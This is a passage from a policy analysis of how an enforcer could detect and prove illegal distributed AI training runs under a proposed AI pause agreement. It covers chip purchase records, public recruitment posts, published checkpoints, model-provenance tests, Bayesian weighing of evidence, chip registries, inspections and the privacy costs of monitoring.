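Rahman considers financial intelligence very well suited to detecting distributed training. Training at the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, one of the largest open models, would take about $441 million of hardware under the limits that Scher and colleagues propose. Rahman argues that a private organisation in a market economy could not easily hide spending on this scale. He compares such spending to "structuring", which means splitting bank transactions to stay below the reporting limit. Banks and investigators regularly catch this, and he suggests that a governing body could similarly audit organisations it suspected of undisclosed purchases.

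The argument is convincing for $441 million, which few organisations could spend without leaving traces in loans, accounts and suppliers' order books. It is much weaker at the lower end of Rahman's range, where a prohibited run needs only a few million dollars of hardware. At Scher and colleagues' prices, the servers that contributed to a typical round of Covenant-72B would together have cost around $10 million. Nvidia alone sells well over $100 billion of data-centre hardware a year, so an order for a few million dollars would not stand out by its size.

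The comparison with structuring is also limited because sellers of AI chips have no general duty to report domestic sales. American banks catch structuring because the law already makes them report cash transactions above $10,000 and watch for customers who stay just below that amount. A pause regime would have to create a similar duty for chip sellers, and it would still need other ways to find chips bought before it took effect.

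With such records, an enforcer could search by buyer rather than by size of payment. A company with no obvious AI business that had bought several servers and sent them to different addresses would be worth questioning, even if it had spent only $2 million. The list of buyers would also provide the short list of sites needed for traffic monitoring. But Rahman's claim covers only private organisations. A government that wanted to hide a run could buy the chips through its own agencies and stop its banks from reporting the purchase.

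## Open recruitment, network membership and published checkpoints

Organisers who depend on strangers for hardware have to publicise the training run, while those who own all their hardware can train without telling anyone. Potential contributors need to know what hardware to bring, which software to install and where to get help. Most will also want to see progress before they commit an expensive server. An enforcer can read this information as easily as a contributor can, without a court order or help from an internet provider.

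### What organisers publish to attract contributors

Early in the Covenant-72B run, Templar Research published a progress report with a link for joining. It said that anyone could take part without approval, that a participant needed at least eight B200 chips or the equivalent to be competitive, and that the run had more than 20 participants. It also gave the model's size, the training text and a target of 1.2 trillion tokens. Months before the run ended, an enforcer could have used these numbers to calculate its planned training compute, about 5.2×10^23 FLOP. The final figure was about 8% lower.

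Some projects also have a live dashboard. Nous Research, for example, shows real-time statistics on Psyche's training runs and invites visitors to contribute computing power. An enforcer could use these statistics to follow a run from day to day. Open projects typically also have chat channels where participants ask for help with their set-up. Their questions may reveal what hardware they own or roughly where they are, although most write under pseudonyms.

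The client software may be the most useful publication. Nous Research publishes its code, and anyone who reads such code can learn which servers the nodes contact and how often they exchange updates. A traffic detector needs this information, and an enforcer could use it to write a separate test for each public project.

Even a tiny project can be this visible. CrowdGPT's model card, *Crowd-v1*, describes a volunteer effort to train a model with about 658 million parameters, and provides the untrained starting weights and a link to the client software. In December 2026, CrowdGPT's public page showed eight contributors in three countries, and its server failed after a surge of attention. By a common rule of thumb, a model of this size needs about 13 billion training tokens, which would take about 5×10^19 FLOP. That is 1/200 of the level at which Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would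 begin monitoring, so no enforcer would need to act. However, the server failure suggests that contributors depended on one central machine, which an enforcer could have asked the operator to switch off.

### A census of runs that wanted to be seen

Researchers can learn a lot about decentralised training from public documents alone. Epoch AI examined more than 100 papers on the subject and published an annotated database of them. It used this work to estimate how large public training runs are and how fast they have grown.

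Outsiders can also check such estimates against each other. Epoch AI put the effective throughput of Templar's network at 9×10^17 FLOP per second. The settings that Lidin and colleagues later published imply much less. An average of 16.9 nodes contributed to each round of 1,270 seconds, and each node processed about 11.8 million tokens per round:

6 × 72.7 billion × 16.9 × 11.8 million / 1,270 s ≈ 7×10^16 FLOP per second

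At the throughput Epoch gives for Templar's network, training Covenant-72B would have taken about six days, but it took six months. Epoch may have used the chips' theoretical maximum throughput. If the lower throughput figure is right, a frontier data centre had over 4,000 times the throughput of Templar's network, rather than about 300 times. Folding@home at its peak had about 35 times the network's throughput, rather than less than three times.

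A mistake like this is fairly easy to correct because the data are public. Missing runs are a more serious problem. Epoch's database covers projects whose developers wrote papers or made announcements, usually because they wanted contributors, investors or scientific credit. A run whose developer publishes nothing won't be in it, so the largest run in the census is only a lower bound on the largest run that exists.

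An enforcer could estimate how many runs the public list misses by comparing it with runs found in some other way. Suppose the list contains 20 runs, and inspectors tracing chip sales find 10, 5 of which are on the list. The list then seems to cover about half of all runs, so the total would be about 40. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that public runs are no easier to find through chip sales than secret ones. They probably are easier to find, so the true total is probably higher than 40.

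### Joining a run to observe it

Anyone can join a permissionless run, including an inspector. There seems to be no published study of inspectors inside a training network, but researchers have studied something similar in BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. People who want the same file form a "swarm" and send each other pieces of it. A server called a tracker gives each newcomer a list of other members' internet addresses.

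In *Spying the World from your Laptop*, Le Blond, Legout and colleagues (2010) used only one machine to monitor BitTorrent for 103 days, and recorded 148 million IP addresses downloading 2 billion copies of files. They also looked for the original source of about 39,000 new files and identified an address for 70% of them. Their two methods for finding the source agreed in 99.99% of the cases where both gave an answer.

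One hundred addresses supplied 30% of the new files, and 1,000 supplied 60%. Le Blond and colleagues found it surprising that anti-piracy groups pursued millions of downloaders instead of a handful of suppliers. Enforcement against a training run could likewise focus on a few targets, because stopping the organisers or the storage service may halt the run without a visit to every node.

However, an address was a poor guide to the person using it. Half of the 20 busiest suppliers used machines at two hosting companies, one French and one German, but the suppliers themselves were probably neither. Of the 1,515 files from the French company, 552 had a Spanish label in their names and only 13 had a French one. Many of the addresses that seemed to belong to very heavy downloaders looked like gateways shared by many people. Participants in a training run can also rent servers abroad, so a list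 of addresses may be little help in deciding which country's police should act.

Copyright holders' agents made worse mistakes when they treated the tracker's list as proof. In 2007 and 2008, Piatek, Kohno and Krishnamurthy used computers at the University of Washington to contact the trackers of tens of thousands of swarms, without downloading or uploading any shared files. *Challenges and Directions for Monitoring P2P File Sharing Networks* reports that they received 122 infringement notices in August 2007 and 281 in May 2008, all of them false. Eighteen of the 2008 notices were for devices that had never taken part in file sharing: three printers, a wireless access point and a desktop computer.

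These numbers show that an address on a membership list is weak evidence, but they don't give a false-alarm rate, because nobody counted the correct notices that other people received. Piatek and colleagues point out that a list can be misleading even if nobody has falsified it. If someone closes a laptop in a café and leaves, the next customer may get the same address while the tracker still lists it. They recommend connecting to the suspected machine and downloading data from it, which is more reliable but takes more resources.

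A few years later, some monitors had started to contact swarm members directly. In *The Unbearable Lightness of Monitoring*, Chothia, Cova and colleagues studied 1,033 swarms between 2009 and 2011 and placed test machines in 66 of them. They identified 856 likely monitors that made direct contact, all in swarms for files on a popular website's "Top 100" lists. Of the monitors that contacted the test machines, 40% did so within three hours, and the slowest took 33 hours.

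These monitors' evidence was still inconclusive, because they never requested any part of the file and so could not prove that anyone was sharing it. They also missed many members because they relied on members accepting incoming connections, which only 16% did in 2009 and 7% in 2011. Members could often recognise the monitors, since 593 of the 856 were already on a public blocklist.

An inspector inside a training run would have some advantages over these monitors. Runs last for months, so a delay of 33 hours hardly matters, and a node that stays at one address for weeks is less likely to be confused with the next user of that address. In a run like Covenant-72B, validators also test a sample of the updates to see whether they improve the model. A device listed as a member by mistake, such as a printer, could not produce a useful pseudo-gradient, so a node whose updates the validators accept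 round after round is very probably training. The inspector would still have to find out who runs it.

How much an inspector gains by joining a run depends on its design. A member of Psyche could collect many other nodes' addresses, but joining Covenant-72B would have revealed little that an outsider could not read on-chain. To be accepted as a Covenant-72B contributor, the inspector would also have needed a server with eight B200 chips and would have had to do useful training, and so help the run that the enforcer wants to stop. INTELLECT-1 and Psyche's 40-billion-parameter model, Consilience, admitted only approved participants, so an inspector would first have had to win the organisers' trust.

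### Estimating a run's size from its checkpoints

Many organisers publish checkpoints during a run to show progress, usually on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. A checkpoint contains all the model's parameters, so anyone can count them. It normally comes with a description of the model's structure, from which anyone can also calculate the parameter count.

An inspector can use a published checkpoint to check a developer's stated parameter count, which may be wrong. CrowdGPT lists 657,787,392 parameters for its model in a table but "approximately 502 million" in the text. The stated structure has 24 layers, a width of 1,536 and a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, which gives exactly the number in the table. With the 50,257-token vocabulary of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the same layers would give 502 million, so the smaller number is probably left over from an earlier version.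 The stated file sizes fit the smaller number, though, so an inspector should download the checkpoint and count its parameters.

The six-times rule then gives an estimate of the training computation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Computing the gradient takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six in total. For Covenant-72B, this gives 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8×10^23 FLOP.

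The estimate leaves out computation spent on rejected updates. In an average round, Covenant-72B's validators rejected about 30% of the updates. If the rejected nodes trained as much as the others, the total computation was about 1.4 times the estimate, or 6.9×10^23 FLOP. This is probably an upper bound, because some of the rejected nodes may have done little real training. A treaty would have to specify whether computation spent on rejected updates counts towards its limit.

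Two dated checkpoints also give the pace of a run:

FLOP per day ≈ 6 × N × (D₂ − D₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

D₁ and D₂ are the token counts at the two dates, t₁ and t₂. Covenant-72B averaged about 2.7×10^21 FLOP a day over its six months. At that pace, it would have passed 10^22 FLOP, where the proposed agreement would require approval and monitoring, within four days of its launch. It would have had to run for about six and a half months longer than it did to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP. The enforcer would have had to detect the run almost immediately, but would then have had plenty of time to monitor it before it reached the ban's threshold.

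A checkpoint does not contain the token count, so outsiders have to rely on the developer for it. The count matters as much to the estimate as the number of parameters. The organisers of an open run may not know it exactly themselves. Templar Research explains that participants can speed up their training with better code or hardware, so they may process more text than the organisers assume. The organisers shorten the computing time when they notice this. For Covenant-72B, an outsider can at least check the claimed total against on-chain participant counts, but most developers publish nothing comparable.

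A developer under a pause would have reason to underreport the number of training tokens. A 72.7-billion-parameter model reaches 10^24 FLOP at about 2.3 trillion tokens, and nobody could tell from the checkpoint file alone whether its developer had used 2.2 trillion or 2.5 trillion. The start date, hardware and choice of training text are also self-reported. The upload date is more reliable because the hosting website records it, but the developer may have finished training long before then.

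Checking the token count against the model's abilities often fails, even though Epoch AI found that INTELLECT-1 performed about as well as a conventional model trained with similar computation. The table shows why this check often fails by comparing models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. The scores come from Lidin and colleagues and Dendrite Holdings.

| Model | Parameters | Reported tokens | Estimated FLOP | MMLU score |
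|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5×10^23 | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4×10^23 | 65.6% |
| Teutonic-I | 8.6 billion | Not reported | Unknown | 75.3% |

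Covenant-72B scored close to K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, which their developers trained in ordinary data centres. The similar scores make its token count plausible, but comparing them could not reveal an error of a factor of two. Consilience used nearly five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 but scored no better than guessing. Teutonic-I had the fewest parameters of the six models and scored highest. Text quality and training method clearly affect test scores too much for a score to be used to estimate a FLOP count.

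Teutonic-I is also the hardest case for the formula. The miners in the contest could train however they liked, so even the organisers may not know the token count. Dendrite Holdings also does not name the contest's starting model in its model card, but the comparison there includes Quasar 10B, an earlier model with the same "Quasar" architecture. If the first miners started from that model, the computation used to train it should count towards Teutonic-I's total.

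### Testing whether one model descends from another

A FLOP limit has to account for the training a model has already had, because developers often start from an existing model. Someone who continued training Covenant-72B would need only another 5.2×10^23 FLOP to reach a limit of 10^24. An enforcer who counted only the new training would put the run at about half the limit.

Developers often don't say where a model came from. Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million models, and *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of models on the site document no parent. A model's parameters usually still resemble its parent's after further training, while models that started from different random numbers show no such resemblance. Several recent tests use this difference to check whether models are related.

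Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare the layers of two models. In the simplest case, a block of layers contains one matrix that transforms its input and a second that produces its output. Multiplying the two gives a square matrix, M. Training tends to produce a similar pattern along M's diagonal in every model, related or not, so the test removes it:

R = M − (tr(M) / d) × I

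Here tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal of M, d is the width of the model and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The test then measures how similar R is in matching blocks of the two models and averages the results. Related models score close to 1 and unrelated ones close to 0.

In trials on small models, this score separated descendants from unrelated models perfectly. Thakur and Khoury also compared Meta's LLaMA-2 with ten public models of the same design, and correctly identified three as related and seven as unrelated. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. The test classifies two models as related if their score is higher than every score from a set of known unrelated models. With seven unrelated models for comparison, it guarantees only that the chance of a false match is at most one in eight. To guarantee a chance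 of at most 1%, an enforcer would need 99 independently trained models of the same design, which may not exist.

*modelDNA* is faster because it reads only 100–300 MB of a model rather than the whole file, which is about 15 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters. It compares this sample with a database of 37 well-known models. In a test on 15 models of documented parentage, it found the right parent for all 13 that had one, and it made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. Even if those comparisons had been fully independent, which they were not, zero errors in 107 would be compatible with a true false-match rate of nearly 3%. That uncertainty hardly matters for one suspicious model that investigators can examine further, but in a scan of all 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, a false-match rate of only 0.1% per model would produce 2,900 false matches.

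*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a test with stronger statistical guarantees. The test calculates the exact probability that two independently trained models would look as similar as the pair being tested, under certain assumptions about how developers trained them. It identified every related pair among the 210 pairs formed from 21 public models, and it still worked after one model had been trained much further. A second version can compare models with different architectures.

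Sometimes an enforcer can use a model only through a website, without access to its parameters. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the text a model produces to test whether it descends from another model. The test relies on models memorizing text from late in training better than text from early on. If a suspect model's memorization pattern matches the order of another model's training text, it probably descends from that model. The test provably limits the chance of a false match, but the tester needs to know the order of the original training text, which usually means asking the developer.

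*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that searches a list of candidates for all of a model's relatives. When two of the 50 candidates were relatives, the method's answers included both 96% of the time and contained 2.1 names on average. This implies roughly one or two wrong names in every ten answers.

These error rates may not hold when a developer is trying to conceal a model's origin. For example, *Stemma* (2026), another test that works from a model's answers, assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to defeat it. Tests that compare parameters also can't recognise distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one's answers. Thakur and Khoury treat such a model as unrelated because it inherits no parameters. An enforcer would have to decide separately whether to count the original model's computation.

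A match between two models does not show which came first, though upload dates often will. It also may not show that their developers worked together. CrowdGPT published its random starting weights, so two groups could download them, train separately and produce models that some tests would classify as related.

Developers may also reject the result. Bin Adil and Aamir describe a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the parameters of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. People argued about the number for days until someone compared it with the correlations between unrelated models, which are typically 0.3 to 0.7. An enforcer would do well to publish such comparisons and to have a neutral laboratory repeat the test before accusing anyone.

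### How a ban would change what organisers publish

Public recruitment gives an enforcer the earliest warning. Covenant-72B's organisers were openly looking for participants about six months before they finished the model. Intermediate checkpoints appear later, but early enough to stop the run. A final checkpoint helps establish what happened and who was responsible, but by the time the enforcer has analysed it, thousands of people may have copied the model.

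These sources depend on organisers who have no reason to avoid publicity. Under a ban, anyone planning a prohibited run would have good reason to recruit privately and to publish checkpoints anonymously or not at all. The number of publicly known runs would then fall whether or not training had stopped, so an enforcer who took the decline as a sign of compliance could be badly wrong. Organisers in countries outside the agreement might continue to advertise, so the public record would remain most useful in the countries where the enforcer had the least power.

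But secrecy would also tend to make a run smaller, because organisers who can't advertise have to find contributors through people they trust, and each new recruit might report them. Covenant-72B suggests that contributors are scarce even when organisers recruit openly and pay them. Lidin and colleagues report that participation fell short of what the schedule required. The organisers had to extend the schedule midway through the run to reach the intended number of tokens. With fewer contributors, a run takes longer, which gives an enforcer more chances to find it. With half as many, Covenant-72B would have taken about a year instead of six months, and reaching 10^24 FLOP would have taken about two years.

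This argument is convincing for projects that rely on many participants, such as those run on home computers. Few volunteers would risk prosecution for a hobby, and nobody can recruit thousands of strangers in secret. A ban would probably end most such projects in the countries that enforced it.

It is much weaker for runs with a few well-equipped participants. INTELLECT-1 never had more than 14 nodes at a time, and its organisers approved each participant. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in six months would take only about twice as many contributors as Covenant-72B had, or the same number with twice the hardware. A group of that size could form through personal contacts. A company or government that owned all the hardware would not need outside contributors, so losing the ability to advertise would not affect it.

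An enforcer could reduce the loss of information by archiving public material before a ban takes effect. Old announcements, code and participant lists would show which organisers know how to run a distributed training network and which accounts have contributed suitable hardware. The archive would cost little and give investigators initial leads if the announcements stopped. It would gradually go out of date as people sold their hardware or newcomers learned the methods, and most of the people in it would have done nothing illegal.

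## From a suspicious trace to a proven training run

A flagged internet line, a paid account or an old recruitment post gives an enforcer a lead but does not prove an offence. The enforcer has to notice that a run exists, locate its nodes, and prove that a particular site took part and that the run broke a limit. A trace that is excellent for one of these tasks can be nearly useless for another.

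### Noticing, locating and proving

Open recruitment and on-chain payments are the best traces for noticing a run, while a checkpoint may appear too late. Traffic records are poor for noticing one because the enforcer would have to search everyone's traffic. If a run leaves no public trace, the enforcer will probably learn of it through chip sales or from someone who knows about it.

Recruitment posts and checkpoints rarely help locate nodes. To find them, the enforcer needs help from companies that can connect an account or internet address to a customer, such as storage hosts, exchanges and internet providers. Traffic records become much more useful once the enforcer has found one node, because its connections may lead to the others.

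Rahman argues that inspecting a single node can expose a whole operation, though how far this is true depends on the run's design. An INTELLECT-1 server's logs would probably have contained the other nodes' addresses, whereas a Covenant-72B server's would have contained only their storage accounts. Rahman also points out that some newer methods let a run continue after it loses nodes, so he recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time.

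Proving that a site is training a model is the hardest task to do from outside. Traffic and electricity records can show that a site behaves like a training node, but other activities can produce the same pattern. MIRI, the institute behind the proposed agreement, concedes in its post *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that the owner of a small cluster could deny doing anything prohibited.

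### What an inspector would look for on site

A server that is training a model holds data that a server merely running one doesn't need. Lidin and colleagues report that, besides the model, each Covenant-72B node had to store the running averages that its training algorithm, AdamW, uses to decide how far to change each parameter. AdamW keeps two of these averages per parameter, which at 32 bits each would take up about 580 GB, four times as much as the finished model. The node also held its assigned training text, the part of its past updates that it had not yet sent, and the credentials for its storage account.

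Finding all this would be good evidence of training. To tie the server to a particular run, an inspector could repeat one round by loading the model as it stood at the start of the round, adding the site's text and unsent updates, training for 30 steps, and comparing the result with the pseudo-gradient that a participant had uploaded. The match would be close but not exact, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes similarly re-running parts of the workloads that known data centres declare, to check that the declarations are true. Nobody seems to have tried this on a distributed run. An easier link would be the private key to a participant's blockchain account, which would connect the server to the payments.

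Much of this evidence disappears when someone switches the machine off, so inspectors would have to arrive with little or no warning.

How much investigators have to prove depends on which rule they are enforcing. If the site has too many chips for an unregistered cluster, they only have to count the chips. They could also prove from a single site that a run needed approval. One Covenant-72B node performed about 5.1×10^18 FLOP per round, so after about 29 days of continuous rounds it would have passed 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which the proposed agreement requires approval. Investigators could establish this from the server's logs.

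To prove a breach of the ban at 10^24 FLOP, however, inspectors would have to add up the work of many sites, because a node that contributed to every round of Covenant-72B would have performed only about 3.2×10^22 FLOP. They might need only one server to do this, since each node downloaded every accepted update and inspectors could use a complete log to count the other contributors. A single log may not be enough in designs where nodes exchange updates only with their neighbours.

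Inspectors would also need to know which model the run started from. Scher and colleagues count any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as "post-training", which they would ban above 10^23 FLOP. Someone who continued training Covenant-72B could therefore use only a tenth as much compute as someone who started from random numbers. Comparing the new model's parameters with Covenant-72B's, as in the tests of descent, could show which limit applies.

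### Adding up the evidence

An enforcer can't inspect every flagged site, so it needs to know how much each new trace should raise its suspicion. Bayes' rule gives the answer, and is simplest when written with odds:

odds after the trace = odds before × P(trace | node) / P(trace | innocent line)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. It measures how many times likelier the trace is at a training node than at an innocent site.

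In the earlier example, a traffic detector flagged 950 real nodes and about 100,000 innocent lines. Suppose the enforcer now checks electricity records for a constant load of at least 8 kilowatts, and finds one at 80% of the nodes and 0.8% of the innocent lines. The likelihood ratio is 100, so the odds become

(950 / 100,000) × 100 = 0.95

or roughly even. Suppose that sales records then show a purchase of AI chips for 60% of the nodes and 3% of the innocent lines. This trace is 20 times likelier at a node, and the odds rise to 0.95 × 20 = 19 to 1. About 95% of the remaining suspects would be real nodes.

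This calculation assumes that the traces are independent, meaning that an innocent line with one trace is no more likely than other innocent lines to have the next. They probably aren't, because a business with its own server room may both upload a lot and draw constant power. Among the innocent lines that the traffic detector flagged, the share with constant power draw might therefore be 8% rather than 0.8%. Innocent businesses with both traces are also more likely to own AI chips, perhaps 15% of them instead of 3%. The table compares the two cases. All the percentages are invented for illustration.

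| Sites that show | Real nodes | Innocent, if traces are independent | Innocent, if traces are related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious traffic | 950 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Also constant power | 760 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Also a chip purchase | 456 | 24 | 1,200 |

When the traces are related, the final odds are 456 to 1,200, so only 28% of the suspects are nodes. The rule still works, but the enforcer has to measure each trace's likelihood ratio among the sites that the earlier tests flagged. A ratio measured on the general public will usually be too high.

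Most of the innocent sites still under suspicion would belong to lawful owners of AI chips, so more evidence of heavy computing would not help clear them. Investigators would learn more from a trace with a different cause, such as a payment from a training network or bursts of traffic that coincide with the rounds of a known run.

Requiring all three traces also leaves out more than half of the nodes. A site without a purchase record should become less suspicious but stay on the list. Assuming independence, the missing record multiplies its odds by 0.40 / 0.97, or about 0.41, a much weaker effect than the factor of 20 for a site that has one.

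Roughly even odds of guilt might justify asking a company for its records, but a search of the premises should require much higher odds. Odds of 19 to 1 would still be a poor basis for punishing anyone without evidence from the site, because one accused owner in 20 would be innocent.

### What is likely to be visible in each case

The traces an enforcer can combine depend on who runs the training. The table gives the most likely situation for each of the three cases, though individual runs could differ.

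| Trace | Open community | Company linking its own sites | Concealed operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Public from the start | Job adverts, but no call for hardware | Private or none |
| Internet traffic | Large, regular transfers | Little, if the sites use private cables | Large, regular transfers |
| Payments | Often on-chain | Large contracts for chips and construction | Private records of purchases or rentals |
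| Checkpoints | Often published during the run | Sometimes published afterwards | Probably none |
| Buildings and power | Nothing unusual | Conspicuous | Nothing unusual at small sites |
| People who know | Anyone who looks | Hundreds of employees | A few people or several hundred |

An open community's public record covers nearly everything except the participants' identities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly suggests that open-source intelligence, the study of public information, might be effective against people who break the rules without hiding it.

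A company's large sites are easy to locate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, chiefly because their cooling equipment is visible from satellites. To learn what the chips are doing, the enforcer would need site access or monitoring devices attached to the hardware, and traces on the public internet would add little.

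A concealed operation is hard even to notice. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite images and electricity records become much less useful below 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive appearance. It uses about 100 kilowatts, similar to millions of ordinary commercial customers. A Covenant-72B node was less than a fifth the size of such a site. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a single open study for the 10,000 figure, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but it's hard to see how a better satellite could identify one server in an office.

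For covert projects, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* therefore relies on whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and financial intelligence about chip rentals and hiring. It also suggests sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for an illegal project to see who would join.

### How other measures compare

Rahman rates six ways of preventing or detecting illegal distributed training. The ratings are one author's qualitative judgements and do not come from tests.

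| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold for registration | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
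| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

The rating for bandwidth caps looks odd because elsewhere in the paper Rahman calls them likely ineffective. He probably means that a cap would work if governments could impose it, which he doubts. In his simulations, cutting each node's connection from 100 to 10 Mb/s makes the hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run about 90 times more expensive. But a government would have to slow everyone's internet, since it could not tell which customers were training.

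A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip, and owners would have to report sales and disposals. Rahman would combine the registry with location checks, in which a chip answers signals from servers at known places. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the time taken to answer limits how far away the chip can be. It would also be a warning if many chips stopped answering.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. They think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips, but that the supply chain for new chips is narrow enough to monitor. They warn that even modest progress in distributed training could force inspectors to monitor small clusters very invasively, and that this monitoring could extend to private homes if gaming hardware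 became useful for such runs. Distributed training has since developed largely as they feared, and participants in Covenant-72B needed only eight chips each.

A registry is weakest on hardware people already own, because most of today's chips can't perform location checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, which would then take another four years to become widespread. A registry without them would depend on sales records and honest owners. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate from Epoch AI's data that about 78% of AI chips can be traced to an owning company. They expect further work to trace many of the others but leave around a million unaccounted for. A registry that covered 99.9% of the world's chips could still miss enough for many training runs the size of Covenant-72B's,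 which used about 160 chips at a time.

A whistleblower programme needs no new hardware and could start immediately. Rahman would base it on the US securities regulator's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. By spring 2026 the US Senate had passed a bill to offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman would extend the rewards to reports of unauthorised training, and expects this to work well because every additional site needs people to set it up and maintain it.

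Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" of verification. One uses security features inside chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. An extremely decentralised network would undermine the layers that depend on chips, but Baker and colleagues think it would probably need many accomplices, any of whom might reveal it.

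This argument is convincing for a run with hundreds of sites. It is less convincing near the proposed ban's threshold, where the runs in Rahman's simulations need only a handful of sites. MIRI says an illegal network would require tens of thousands of nodes, but Rahman's later paper puts the number below 5,000 even at 10^26 FLOP. Baker and colleagues count 287 credited contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but the Covenant-72B paper has only nine authors, and a concealed group of around 20 participants could rely on personal contacts. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the staff a project needs, although someone would still have to install the servers.

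Whistleblowers can also be outsiders. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) counts contractors and local residents who notice something suspicious among them. An electrician who wires several server rooms for the same unknown customer might be a better source than a committed member of the project.

**Challenge inspections** are short-notice visits to a suspected site. They can provide the proof that other measures can't, but only after something else has identified the site, so Baker and colleagues treat inspections for hidden clusters as a supplement to their six layers.

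The number of inspections would also be limited. Rahman's precedent is the inspections that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear facilities, at 18 a year. Even in the favourable version of the example above, 480 suspects remained after three traces. Visiting them all at that rate would take almost 27 years. International inspectors could therefore handle only the most serious cases, and national police would have to visit the rest.

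Police visits would be little use if the government itself were behind the run. In the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council approves challenge inspections, and its proactive decisions need the consent of every member. The first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. Each country would still have its own intelligence services, but they would not provide the same kind of assurance as inspecting the server.

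### Whether registration would have caught Covenant-72B

Based on Rahman's figures for Nvidia chips of the same generation, a standard Covenant-72B node was equivalent to 18.2 H100s, 14% over the 16 that the agreement would allow outside a monitored facility. The agreement also limits memory to 1,280 GB, the total for 16 H100s. By the same figures, the node had 1,536 GB, 20% over the limit.

Registration would therefore have made enforcement much easier, because an inspector who found one of these servers outside a monitored facility could have proved a violation without investigating the training.

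However, the margins are small, and the organisers chose eight chips for technical reasons when no such rule existed. A ban would give them reason to use smaller nodes. The agreement tries to prevent this by treating chips "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster, however small each site is. But the enforcer can apply this clause only after showing that the sites are connected, which again requires combining traces.

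The memory limit is a more practical obstacle. MIRI added it to the definition in 2026 after studying distributed training. Rahman estimates it would force an illegal operation to use about five times as many nodes for an equally good model, and raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by roughly 50%. In an earlier post, MIRI had said the cost would nearly double. More nodes require more purchases, premises and people, which all create further traces.

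Rahman considers the burden on everyone else low, partly because a typical eight-chip server has only 640 GB of memory. That was true of H100 servers, but eight B200s have more than twice as much. A university or small company with a single current server would already have to register it and accept monitoring. As chips improve, a fixed threshold will cover more owners like these, so the register would list more suspects, and nearly all of those listed would be innocent.

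## What the monitoring would cost in privacy

Searching internet traffic for training nodes would affect nearly everyone with an internet connection, whereas a chip register affects only people who own AI hardware. An enforcer choosing which traces to monitor therefore has to consider how many uninvolved people the monitoring would affect and what it would reveal about them.

### Whose data each trace exposes

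The table ranks the main traces by the number of uninvolved people whose data the enforcer would process. The figures are rough guesses for a country with 100 million internet lines, each shared by an average of 2.5 people.

| Trace | Uninvolved people | What it can reveal besides training |
|---|---|---|
| Flow records of all lines | About 250 million | Services a household uses, when people are at home |
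| Exchange records of all customers | Tens of millions | Savings, investments, identity documents |
| Membership of related online communities | Thousands | Interests, associates, approximate location |
| On-chain payments to known participants | Hundreds | The account's other income and spending |
| Public posts about a run | Hundreds | Opinions, past projects |

The addresses in flow records can show that someone in a household contacted a clinic, a dating service or a political party.

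Payment tracing appears twice because its reach depends on where the search starts. An investigator who started with Covenant-72B's 70 or so identities would look only at those accounts and the people they traded with. But blockchain records are permanent, so once someone connects an account to a name, anyone can read every payment the account has ever made, including donations and purchases unrelated to AI.

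An inspector who joins a project's chat channel will find students, hobbyists and critics as well as people with servers. Many of them expect to stay anonymous. Public posts are the least sensitive source because their authors chose to publish them, but an archive kept for enforcement would preserve posts that people later delete, and years of someone's posts reveal more than any one post.

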